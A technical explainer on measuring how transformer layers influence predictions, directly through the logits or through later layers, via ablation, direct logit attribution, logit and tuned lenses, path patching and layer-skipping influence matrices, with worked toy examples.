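# How each transformer layer's output is used by later layers and by the final prediction

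## The two routes from a layer to the prediction

Most current large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next word or word-piece. Each layer computes a result from the vectors built up so far and adds it to the total. That result can affect the prediction in two ways. Later layers can use it as input, or it can stay in the total until the end and shift the prediction directly. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to measure how much of each layer's influence takes each route.

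The answer bears on what a model uses its depth for. An eighty-layer model can perform eighty computations in sequence, each building on the last, but training does not necessarily produce such a chain. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes an unsettled debate. One view is that early layers guess statistically likely words and later layers use context to refine the guess. Other researchers conclude that deeper models do not use their extra layers for more complex computation.

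### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model keeps a vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. Its starting value is the token's vector from an embedding matrix. Each layer reads the stream, which means taking it as input, and writes to it, which means adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

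A layer, or block, consists of an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, each head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones. It then applies a linear map to the stream at each of these positions and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at its own position. The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that early transformers normalised the output of each sublayer, while modern ones normalise its input. With this second arrangement, called pre-layer normalisation, each sublayer takes a rescaled copy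 of the stream as input, and the stream itself stays a plain running sum.

Let $h_{l-1}$ be the stream that enters layer $l$, with layers numbered from 1 to $L$ and $h_0$ the embedding. In the form that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use, apart from the numbering, layer $l$ computes

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l))$$

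$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

The contribution of the layer is what it adds, $c_l = a_l + m_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$. After the last layer, a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$$

A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Unrolling the stream

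Because every update is an addition, the final stream is the embedding plus all the contributions:

$$h_L = h_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L$$

This is an identity and involves no approximation. The final normalisation is the one complication. Its usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which gives

$$\mathrm{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\,(h_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_L)\,G\,W_U$$

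where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, taking out one contribution also rescales all the others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with this by holding $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run, after which every contribution adds its own separate amount to the logits. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) simplifies further and puts the identity in place of the normalisation's derivative.

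Each $c_l$ in the formula depends on the earlier layers, because it is computed from $h_{l-1}$, which contains every earlier contribution. For example, the vector that layer 10 adds at the fifth token goes directly into the logits at that position, which score the sixth token. Layers 11 and up also read this vector at the fifth position, so it can change what they add there. In those layers, attention heads at the sixth and later positions can read it and carry it into the streams that predict the seventh and later tokens. The vector has no direct route to those later predictions, so it can affect them only through attention heads.

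The last layer has only the direct route. No layer comes after it, and its own heads read the streams as they stood before it added anything. (Studies that treat the sublayers separately find one more reader, since the last MLP still reads what the last attention sublayer wrote.)

### Direct, indirect and total effect

The terms for these two routes, direct effect and indirect effect, come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to language models and illustrates it with an example from Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug's direct effect is the effect it would have if patients' aspirin use stayed the same. Its indirect effect is the effect it has by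 changing their aspirin use.

McGrath and colleagues apply the definitions to the parts of a transformer. Suppose an experimenter replaces a layer's contribution $c$ with another vector $c'$.

- The total effect is the change in the logits when the model recomputes all later layers.
- The direct effect is the change in the logits when every later contribution keeps its ordinary value.
- For the indirect effect the layer keeps its ordinary contribution $c$, while all later contributions take the values they would have had under $c'$.

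With $\sigma$ held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, so a layer's direct and indirect effects add up exactly to its total effect, however nonlinear the later layers are. Nonlinearity causes problems when someone tries to divide the indirect effect among particular later layers. The sum is also less certain in studies that change a word in the prompt and measure how much of the effect passes through a given internal component. Vig and colleagues did this in their study of gender bias in GPT-2 and found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), which takes the same approach, points out that under their definitions only linear models guarantee this.

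### What to put in a removed layer's place

All three effects depend on the choice of the replacement output $c'$. Replacing a component's output to see what depends on it is called ablation. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which for a whole layer amounts to skipping it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text.

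The choice of ablation method determines what the experiment removes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is not inherently a neutral state for a component. If a layer adds roughly the same large vector on every input, later layers may have come to rely on that vector, and zero ablation removes it too. Mean and resample ablation keep it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. A layer may therefore look vital under zero ablation and marginal under mean ablation without the results contradicting each other.

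A more serious weakness is that any replacement can put the model into a state that never arises in normal use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the component carried. "Spoofing" is the harm that the replacement value does by acting as false information, either because the model treats the text as some other text or because it receives a mixture of signals that never arose in training. To estimate the harm from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm overall. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete as much information about the input as that constant does, so any extra harm they cause must come from spoofing.

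The test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple away, and the model has to supply John's name. For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant increased the loss by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By this measure, most of the damage that the standard methods record is an artefact. These percentages come from one task on one small model from 2019, so they can't be assumed to hold for today's systems, but the direction of the bias follows from the argument and should hold more widely.

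The problem remains in newer work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention commonly push internal vectors outside their natural range, which is harmless in some cases and misleading in others. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that estimates from swapping in activations contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original vector and its substitute. Skipping an entire layer makes this distance large.

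This weakness affects direct effects less than total and indirect effects, which require the later layers to run on the altered stream. To compute a direct effect, an experimenter keeps every later contribution at its ordinary value, so no layer processes the unusual vector. The result still depends on the reference value, but the rest is simple arithmetic on the logits. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect therefore means comparing a fairly reliable number with a less reliable one.

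### A network with three layers

A three-layer network with one position and no normalisation shows how the effects combine. The stream is a single number that starts at 1, and the layers add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 times their input to it. Layer 1 receives 1 and adds 0.5. Layer 2 receives 1.5 and adds 0.6. Layer 3 receives 2.1 and adds 0.42, so the output is 2.52.

If we now skip layer 1, layer 2 reads 1 and adds 0.4, layer 3 reads 1.4 and adds 0.28, and the output is 1.68. The output has fallen by 0.84, which is the total effect of layer 1. Of this, 0.50 is layer 1's own contribution, which reached the output directly. Another 0.20 passed through layer 2 alone, since that layer's contribution fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Layer 3's contribution fell by 0.14. Of that, 0.10 passed through layer 3 alone, because layer 1's 0.5 was missing from what it read, and 0.04 passed through both later layers, because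 layer 2's contribution had shrunk.

| Layer | Reads | Adds (direct effect) | Output without it | Total effect | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 0.42 | 100% |

The general method of splitting a network into paths predates language-model interpretability. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, applied it to image-recognition networks, where each path either passes through or bypasses each layer. A network with $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a layer removes half of them. The toy network has eight paths, and the four that pass through layer 1 contribute 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04. *On residual network depth* (2025) is one of several later attempts to formalize this description.

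In the toy network each path has a definite size because every layer is linear. This changes if layer 3 instead adds 0.1 times the square of its input. Removing layer 1's 0.5 from that input then lowers layer 3's contribution by 0.185, and the smaller contribution from layer 2 would alone lower it by 0.080. Together the two changes lower it by 0.245, which is 0.020 less than their sum, and this difference can't be assigned to either path. Real layers are nonlinear, so the amount of influence measured "through layer 30" depends on what the experimenter did with the remaining layers.

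### How much of the pattern position explains

The direct share in the table rises from 60% to 83% to 100%. It would be easy to conclude that the early layer feeds further processing and that the late ones specialise in writing the output. But the three layers all do the same kind of thing, and the last one reaches 100% only because nothing comes after it. Even identical layers show the rise. If each of the three adds 0.3 times what it reads, the shares are 59%, 77% and 100%. In a chain of $L$ such layers, each with multiplier $g$, the direct share of layer $l$ is

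$$\frac{1}{(1+g)^{L-l}}$$

which climbs smoothly towards 1 whatever positive value $g$ takes.

This effect also appears in measurements of real models. McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP sublayer of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a factual answer. Early sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while very late sublayers had no notable effect except a direct one. McGrath and colleagues note that the late result makes sense because few layers remain downstream. The early result is more informative, because a layer's early position explains why its indirect effect can be large but not why its direct effect nearly vanishes. In the toy network, layer 1 keeps a direct share of 60%.

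A finding about late layers is evidence about what the model learned only if it exceeds the positional baseline. It can do so if the change comes earlier in the network than the baseline predicts. A layer in the middle of an eighty-layer model still has forty later layers that could use its output, so if removing it barely affects any of them, a shortage of later layers is not the reason. The change can also be more abrupt than the baseline predicts, since identical layers produce a smooth curve.

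Two further patterns exist before training. The first is that later layers contribute proportionally less to the stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that at initialisation all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length, while the stream they add to keeps growing. For example, if 64 vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is eight times as long as any one of them, so the next such vector is only an eighth as long as that sum.

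The other pattern is dependence between layers. In the toy network, layer 2 adds 0.6 with layer 1 present and 0.4 without it, so a third of what it adds depends on layer 1. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the same ratio for neighbouring layers in seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. At initialisation, or at the earliest checkpoint the developers had released, the average ratio was already between 0.30 and 0.43, depending on the model. By the end of training it had risen to between 0.52 and 0.80, which is 1.62 to 2.05 times the starting value. Training therefore strengthens the dependence, but about half or more of the final ratio was present at or near the start. Their method skips layers, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation, and it covers only neighbouring layers.

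### What refinement and direct writing would look like

Two hypotheses about late layers often appear together but imply different results. Iterative refinement is the idea that successive layers make small corrections to one estimate of the output. If it holds, the predictions that the logit lens reads from the residual stream at intermediate layers should move steadily towards the final one. Each layer's contribution should be small relative to the stream and point in a direction that reduces the remaining error.

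The hypothesis is less definite about how later layers respond to a removal, because it comes in two versions. In the first, the corrections are independent of one another, so skipping one layer should leave the later contributions unchanged. Veit and colleagues leaned towards this version. In a 54-module image network, they found that deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference to accuracy, and they concluded that the paths do not strongly depend on each other. However, stable accuracy is only indirect evidence of independence, and Kim and Lim's results count against full independence in language models. When they subtracted from the stream only the part of a layer's output that depended on its neighbour, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 6.6-fold in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.0-fold when they subtracted a random vector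 of the same length. In the second version, each layer responds to whatever error is left, so later layers should supply part of a skipped layer's correction, making the total effect of skipping it smaller than the direct effect.

Direct writing is the claim that a layer influences the prediction mainly through its direct effect. If so, removing the layer should change the logits at its own position by about the direct effect, and should barely change later layers' contributions or the predictions at later positions. The claim concerns only the route, not what the layer writes. A layer that writes an answer in a single large step, with no earlier estimate resembling it, can still count as a direct writer.

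Csordás and colleagues argue that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B matter to the current prediction but depend little on one another and have little effect on later tokens. A layer that acted mainly through later layers would instead have a small direct effect on the prediction but a large total effect, and it would visibly change what those layers add to the residual stream.

The ratio of direct to total effect cannot show by itself which route a layer's output takes, because indirect effects can be negative. If the third layer of the toy network subtracted half of what it read, layer 1 would have a direct effect of 0.50 and a total effect of 0.35, a direct share of 143%. With a milder subtraction, the indirect gains and losses could cancel, and the direct share would be exactly 100% even though both later layers had read layer 1's output and responded to it. Distinguishing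 that case from one in which layer 1 affects the prediction only directly requires a record of how each later layer's contribution changed.

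## Measuring what a layer writes straight to the logits

The standard way to measure a layer's direct effect is direct logit attribution, which splits each logit into one term per layer. The experimenter records the vector that each layer adds to the stream during a single ordinary run of the model, then calculates all the terms from those vectors.

### Splitting a logit into terms

Take the contribution $c_l$ that layer $l$ makes at the last position of a prompt. The final normalisation comes first, with its scale frozen as McGrath and colleagues froze it: the experimenter divides $c_l$ by $\sigma(h_L)$, the size of the complete final stream in the same run. Multiplying the result by the gains and the unembedding matrix gives the layer's term

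$$d_l = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\,c_l\,G\,W_U$$

which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If the entry for "Paris" is 2, the layer's vector accounts for 2 points of that token's final logit.

These terms and the embedding's term $d_0$ sum exactly to the model's logits because they are all divided by the same number. Dividing each contribution by its own size would give every layer's vector the same length, and the terms would no longer sum to anything the model computes.

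The same arithmetic works for smaller parts of a layer. A layer's term is the sum of an attention term and an MLP term, and the attention term is the sum of its heads' terms. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also splits each head's term among the positions the head reads from. Each position's share is its attention weight multiplied by how far the vector the head writes from that position points towards the answer token. In one illustration, a model has to answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but scores about zero, because the vector it writes is unrelated to "Yuki". Another head has a weight of only 0.08 but scores 1.3.

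By the middle of the network, attention has mixed the streams, so a position's share of a logit differs from the share of the word at that position. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) traces the mixture back to the input words. In its example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word, "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's stream and a quarter of the second's, so it gets credit for 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

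Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself and attribution needs a point of comparison. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues use the difference between two candidate words, such as "has" and "have". Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, considered two other options when they studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions labelled A to D. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary can give a large term to components that merely favour the four letters over all other tokens. Subtracting the average logit of the four letters, which is the option they used, removes that effect and isolates the choice between the letters.

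### What the frozen scale hides

A small example shows what can go wrong when the divisor stays fixed. Suppose the stream has two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The logit of A is the first entry of the normalised stream, and the logit of B is minus that entry. The embedding is (0, 1), layer 1 adds (1, 0) and layer 2 adds (0, 6). The final stream is (1, 7), its root-mean-square size is 5, and the logits are 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B.

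Direct logit attribution attributes all of this to layer 1. Layer 2's term is zero because it wrote only to an entry that the unembedding ignores. Yet without layer 2, the stream would be (1, 1), its size would be 1, and the logits would be 1 and −1. The method therefore omits layer 2's effect of lowering the probability of A from 88% to 60%.

With RMSNorm, a change of scale multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor. This can't change which token ranks first, but it changes that token's probability. A layer can therefore affect the model's confidence by changing the norm of the final residual stream, and freezing the scale hides this effect.

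In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing a single component usually changes the final scale only slightly. They warn that this may not hold for the last few layers, which contribute most of the final stream's size, especially if an experimenter replaces their outputs with zeros. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the layers that are supposed to write the prediction directly.

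A stricter test is to replace the scale with a constant that is the same for every input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did this at every normalisation step in small models with one to four layers. A model passed if its output still matched the original's on at least 90% of inputs. They had models that could handle inputs longer than those in training for eight algorithmic tasks, and at least one such model passed on each task. On formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules), five of the fourteen models that could handle longer strings depended on the ordinary normalisation. They also cite Baroni and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning can adapt trained language models to constant scales with little loss of performance. Many models can evidently work well with a constant scale. But because fine-tuning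 changes the weights, Baroni and colleagues' result does not show that the scale was unimportant in the original model.

### Reading the accumulated stream

Direct logit attribution is easy to confuse with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens decodes the whole stream after layer $l$, including everything that earlier layers wrote, and it uses that stream's own scale:

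$$\mathrm{lens}_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_l)}\,(h_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_l)\,G\,W_U$$

The two methods are closely related. Adding up the direct terms of the embedding and the first $l$ layers gives

$$d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_l = \frac{\sigma(h_l)}{\sigma(h_L)}\,\mathrm{lens}_l$$

so the running total of the direct terms ranks the tokens exactly as the logit lens does at that layer. The difference lies in what each number says about a particular layer. If layer 25 writes strongly towards "Paris" and nothing overwrites it, the logit lens still shows "Paris" at layer 40, even if layer 40 has added nothing relevant. Comparing the lens before and after layer 40 does not quite isolate that layer's term either, because the scale has changed as well.

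The logit lens can also miss information the model needs for its answer, because a middle layer may hold it in a form that the final unembedding can't read. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by fitting a separate map for each layer. Each map multiplies the stream by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and training adjusts it so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

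This makes the tuned lens better for finding information but unsuitable for measuring the direct effect. If it recovers the right answer at layer 20, the stream there contains enough information for a fairly simple map to produce that answer. The model has no such map, so its later layers may still have to do the conversion. Direct logit attribution remains a valid measurement even when a contribution is in a form the unembedding can't decode, because the direct effect is only what the model's own unembedding adds to the logits from that vector.

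| Method | What it decodes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | One layer's contribution | How much does this vector itself add to each final logit? |
| Logit lens | The stream after a layer | What would the model predict if it stopped here? |
| Tuned lens | The same stream after a fitted map | How much of the final prediction can a simple map recover from here? |

Many papers also use "logit lens" to mean unembedding a single component's output, which is a form of direct logit attribution in this report's terminology.

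### Patching the path to the logits

An experimenter can also measure the direct effect without freezing the scale. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did this for GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next number is above 32. Their main measure was the total probability of years after the starting year minus that of the other years, and the intact model scored 81.7%.

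For each sentence they made a counterpart in which the start year ended in 01. Suppose that a component adds $c$ to the final position in the original sentence and $c'$ in the counterpart. Path patching to the logits makes the swap only at the very end of the network:

$$\mathrm{logits}' = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L - c + c')\,W_U$$

All the later layers have already run on the ordinary stream, so their contributions stay as they were. The final normalisation then computes a new scale for the altered stream. The change in the logits is the component's direct effect, with the influence on the scale included. (The same technique can deliver the swapped vector to a chosen later layer instead.)

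This method also uses a different baseline from direct logit attribution, comparing a component's contribution with what the component writes when the start year is 01 instead of with zero. This removes anything the component adds to every sentence of this kind, such as a general push towards two-digit numbers.

The MLPs of the last four layers (MLPs 8 to 11, counting from 0) and one attention head had the largest direct effects. Hanna and colleagues then compared the damage from swapping an MLP's output only on its way to the logits with the damage from swapping it only on its way to the later MLPs. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the direct share in a chain of identical layers, with the multiplier set at 0.56 to match the result for MLP 8.

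| Component | Loss of performance, direct route | Loss, through later MLPs | Direct share of the two | Share in a chain of identical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% | 26% | 26% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% | 47% | 41% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% | 78% | 64% |

MLP 11 has no later layer to act through. The shares are rough, because losses measured in probabilities don't add up the way logits do. They rise only somewhat faster than would be expected from a layer's position alone. The figures show that MLP 8 acts mainly through later layers and MLP 10 mainly by writing straight to the logits, but they are weak evidence that training has given late MLPs a special role in writing to the logits.

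Hanna and colleagues also used path patching to check the simpler method. They unembedded the outputs of the most important neurons in MLP 10 without normalisation and compared the results with the direct effects from patching. Both methods showed the same pattern of which years each neuron raised or lowered, and only the magnitudes differed. They report the same for whole MLPs and heads. On this task, the simpler method therefore correctly identified which tokens a component promotes, but its effect sizes were less reliable.

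### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a much larger model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They computed the direct term of every head and MLP at the final position on 128 prompts from six subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The 45 components with the largest terms, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the correct letter. These are fewer than 1% of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs. The head with the largest term is in layer 40, only halfway through the model.

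They then measured the total effect of each of the 45 components. They took a component's output from a run on one question, inserted it into a run on another, let the later layers recompute, and recorded how far the logits moved towards the answer to the first question. The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat".

The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggest that later parts of the model might weaken logits that have become too strong. They also suggest that the difference could be an artefact of mixing the internal vectors of two prompts, or of freezing the scale when computing the direct effect.

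Head 18 in layer 24 was an exception to the pattern in the opposite direction, with a small direct effect and a very large total effect. At the final position, it attends to the text of the correct answer and copies information about it into the stream. Heads in later layers use that information to find the matching label and raise the logit of its letter. Head 18 therefore matters mostly because it affects where the later heads attend. Its direct effect was just large enough to put it among the 45, but its rank didn't reflect its importance.

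When the researchers inserted the outputs of all 45 components together, the model recovered most of its performance on the inserted question. This confirms that the set matters, but it does not show that the direct route is sufficient, because later components outside the set could respond to the inserted vectors.

### Outputs that act through later layers

A correctly calculated direct term can still be misleading about what a component does. In the GPT-2 study, several attention heads copy the start year to the final position. When Hanna and colleagues unembedded these heads' outputs, the start year was the most strongly promoted token in the vocabulary. Predicting the start year would be wrong, because the end year has to be later. The heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which use it to raise the logits of later years.

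The output looks like a prediction partly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A vector that identifies "32" for later layers is therefore likely to raise the logit of "32" as well. Similarly, MLP 8's output unembeds to a clear pattern centred on the start year, with no sign of the greater-than rule. The patching results show that MLP 8 acts mainly through the MLPs after it, although this pattern alone might suggest that it raises the start year's logit directly.

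Huang and colleagues propose interpreting each output according to where it goes. They translate small transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLPs. They first remove the connections that have no effect on the model's behaviour. If a remaining output goes to the unembedding, they convert it into token scores. If it helps determine where a later head attends, they look at which pairs of inputs produce strong attention. They describe this as an adaptation of the logit lens that accounts for downstream effects the original leaves out.

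The argument also holds for large models, but the remedy may not work for them. The remedy depends on cutting the program down to a few connections, and the experiments used small models trained on tasks such as sorting and copying. A four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string initially became a program of more than 16 million lines, which pruning reduced to three. Huang and colleagues think that a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but that parts of one might.

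### Correcting for later processing with a tuned lens

Another possible remedy is to pass a component's output through the tuned lens's map for that layer before unembedding it. The map for layer 20, for example, roughly approximates what layers 21 onwards do to the stream, so the result includes some of the component's effects that depend on later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* used a tuned lens to check whether its method was biased towards late layers.

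The method ranks attention heads by how much they write towards the right answer from the passage that contains the relevant fact. It assumes that a head's output goes straight to the unembedding, an assumption that is more accurate near the end of the network. In the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B, the top heads were mostly in late layers, which could have been a real feature of the models or a result of the assumption. After the correction with a tuned lens, the top heads in Gemma-3-27B were still concentrated in late layers. A separate test that swapped activations and let later layers respond also put the top ten heads of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B in the upper layers.

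The results for individual heads were less stable. The top ten heads by direct contribution and the top ten by activation swapping had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Direct contributions were therefore a fairly reliable guide to which region of the network matters, but a poor guide to which individual heads matter most. The tuned lens correction is also limited because it applies one fixed map per layer. It can only approximate what later layers do on average, while how a later attention head uses a vector depends on the prompt.

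The same work found that a large direct contribution is not enough to make a head important. The researchers disabled heads by replacing their query vectors, which determine what the heads attend to, with an average. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 top-ranked heads reduced the model's score on the retrieval task from 0.401 to zero. When they disabled heads that also contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the relevant passage, the score stayed near its original level, much as it did when they disabled heads at random.

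### Contributions that later layers erase

Large direct terms can also cancel. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector that middle layers use for an intermediate step, and this vector happens to add 5 to the logit of "Paris". Layer 20 then removes the vector by writing its negative. Direct logit attribution correctly reports +5 for layer 10 and −5 for layer 20, which sum to zero. These values are side effects of writing and erasing an intermediate result, so they don't show that either layer's role is to raise or lower the logit of "Paris". A study of a four-layer language model with GELU activations (a common nonlinear function in MLPs) described this kind of erasure as memory management and showed that it can make direct logit attribution misleading.

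Erasure is particularly easy to miss in summaries that count only positive terms, such as the 80% figure for Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues left components with consistently negative direct effects out of that total. If some of those negative terms cancel positive ones, part of the 80% does not reach the final logits.

If layer 20 erases whatever layer 10 writes, removing layer 10 also removes the erasure, so the total effect through this pair of layers is zero. A large direct effect with a small total effect can therefore be a sign of erasure, but it does not prove it, because other components sometimes compensate when an experimenter intervenes on the network, which also shrinks the total effect. Unlike compensation, which appears only after the intervention, erasure is already present in the original run as a negative term from the later layer.

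Lieberum and colleagues recommend filtering a list of direct writers by total effect to remove false positives, but they could not make this work for their own list of 45 components, so they kept them all. Each component's total effect varied widely across 1,024 prompts. Head 26 in layer 30, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable effect on some prompts. When the correct answer was B, almost all the components had negative total effects, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

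## Removing a layer and recording the change in every later layer

To find out which later layers use a layer's output, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. A layer's total effect on the logits does not show this. Their results form an influence matrix, with a row for each skipped layer and a column for each later layer.

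### The skipping experiment

The model first runs on a prompt as usual, and the experimenter records the contribution $c_l$ of every layer at every position. The model then runs on the same prompt again, but layer $s$ adds nothing, so the stream leaves that layer exactly as it entered. With bars for values from the second run, this means

$$\bar h_s = \bar h_{s-1}$$

The later layers run on the altered stream and produce contributions $\bar c_l$. For each layer $l$ above $s$, the matrix entry is the length of the change divided by the length of the ordinary contribution:

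$$E(s,l)=\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

An entry of 0 means layer $l$ added the same vector in both runs. An entry of 1 means the change in that vector had the same length as the vector the layer ordinarily adds, which would happen, for example, if the layer stopped adding anything. A layer that added the exact opposite of its usual vector would score 2, but the published heat maps cap the colour scale at 1.

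The formula gives a separate value at every position of every prompt, and Csordás and colleagues kept only the largest. They reasoned that a model might need some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires deep computation, and that an average could hide this. They also measured the Euclidean distance between the two runs' output probabilities, and again kept the largest value.

Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and therefore 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. The prompts were 10 random examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Csordás and colleagues concentrated on maths because earlier studies had found that maths performance was unusually sensitive to removing layers. They repeated the experiment on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, and Qwen 3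 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The final version of the paper also covers the OLMo 2 family.

### Future-only and local versions

In the basic procedure, every change affects the layers after it. If the experimenter skips layer 10, layer 30's output may change because layer 30 normally reads layer 10's vector, or because it reads layer 20's output, which has also changed. The basic procedure also records changes at all positions, including the token where the missing vector would have been.

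A second version tests whether the model uses a layer's output at one token when it processes later tokens. The experimenter picks a random position $t$, skips layer $s$ only at positions up to $t$, and records changes only after $t$. Layer $s$ still runs and adds its usual vectors at the later positions, so the change can reach them only through attention heads in higher layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), which applies the same method, tries several values of $t$ and takes the maximum over those too.

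The local version keeps the change from spreading. It subtracts layer $s$'s contribution from the input of a single later layer and leaves everything else as it was in the ordinary run. If $c_l(x)$ stands for what layer $l$ adds when it receives the stream $x$, the entry is

$$E_{\text{local}}(s,l)=\frac{\lVert c_l(h_{l-1})-c_l(h_{l-1}-c_s)\rVert}{\lVert c_l(h_{l-1})\rVert}$$

This formula follows the preprint's verbal description, which does not match its printed formula. The printed formula subtracts $h_s$, which in the preprint's numbering is the whole stream entering layer $s$. Subtracting it would remove the embedding and everything the earlier layers added, leaving layer $s$ with an input of zero. The results fit the verbal description better, because removing the whole stream should greatly change almost every layer just above $s$. The published maps instead show isolated bright spots,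 some of them far from the skipped layer. If the experiments used the printed formula, the local maps would show how much each layer depends on everything added before layer $s$.

### The matrix for the three-layer network

In the toy network described earlier, the stream starts at 1 and the layers add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 times their inputs. Both single-position versions of the calculation are easy to do by hand.

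| Skipped layer | Later layer | Adds normally | Adds, change carried forward | Entry | Adds, local version | Local entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 33% | 0.32 | 24% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 29% | 0.30 | 29% |

The two versions differ only for layers 1 and 3, because only that pair has a layer between them. The local entry leaves out the part of the change that passes through layer 2.

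The matrix can also show influence that cancels out in the logits. Suppose layer 3 instead subtracts two-sevenths of what it reads. The output is then 1.5 with layer 1 and 1.0 without it, so layer 1's total effect equals its direct effect, 0.5. But skipping layer 1 changes layer 2's contribution from 0.6 to 0.4 and layer 3's from −0.6 to −0.4, so both entries in the matrix are 33%.

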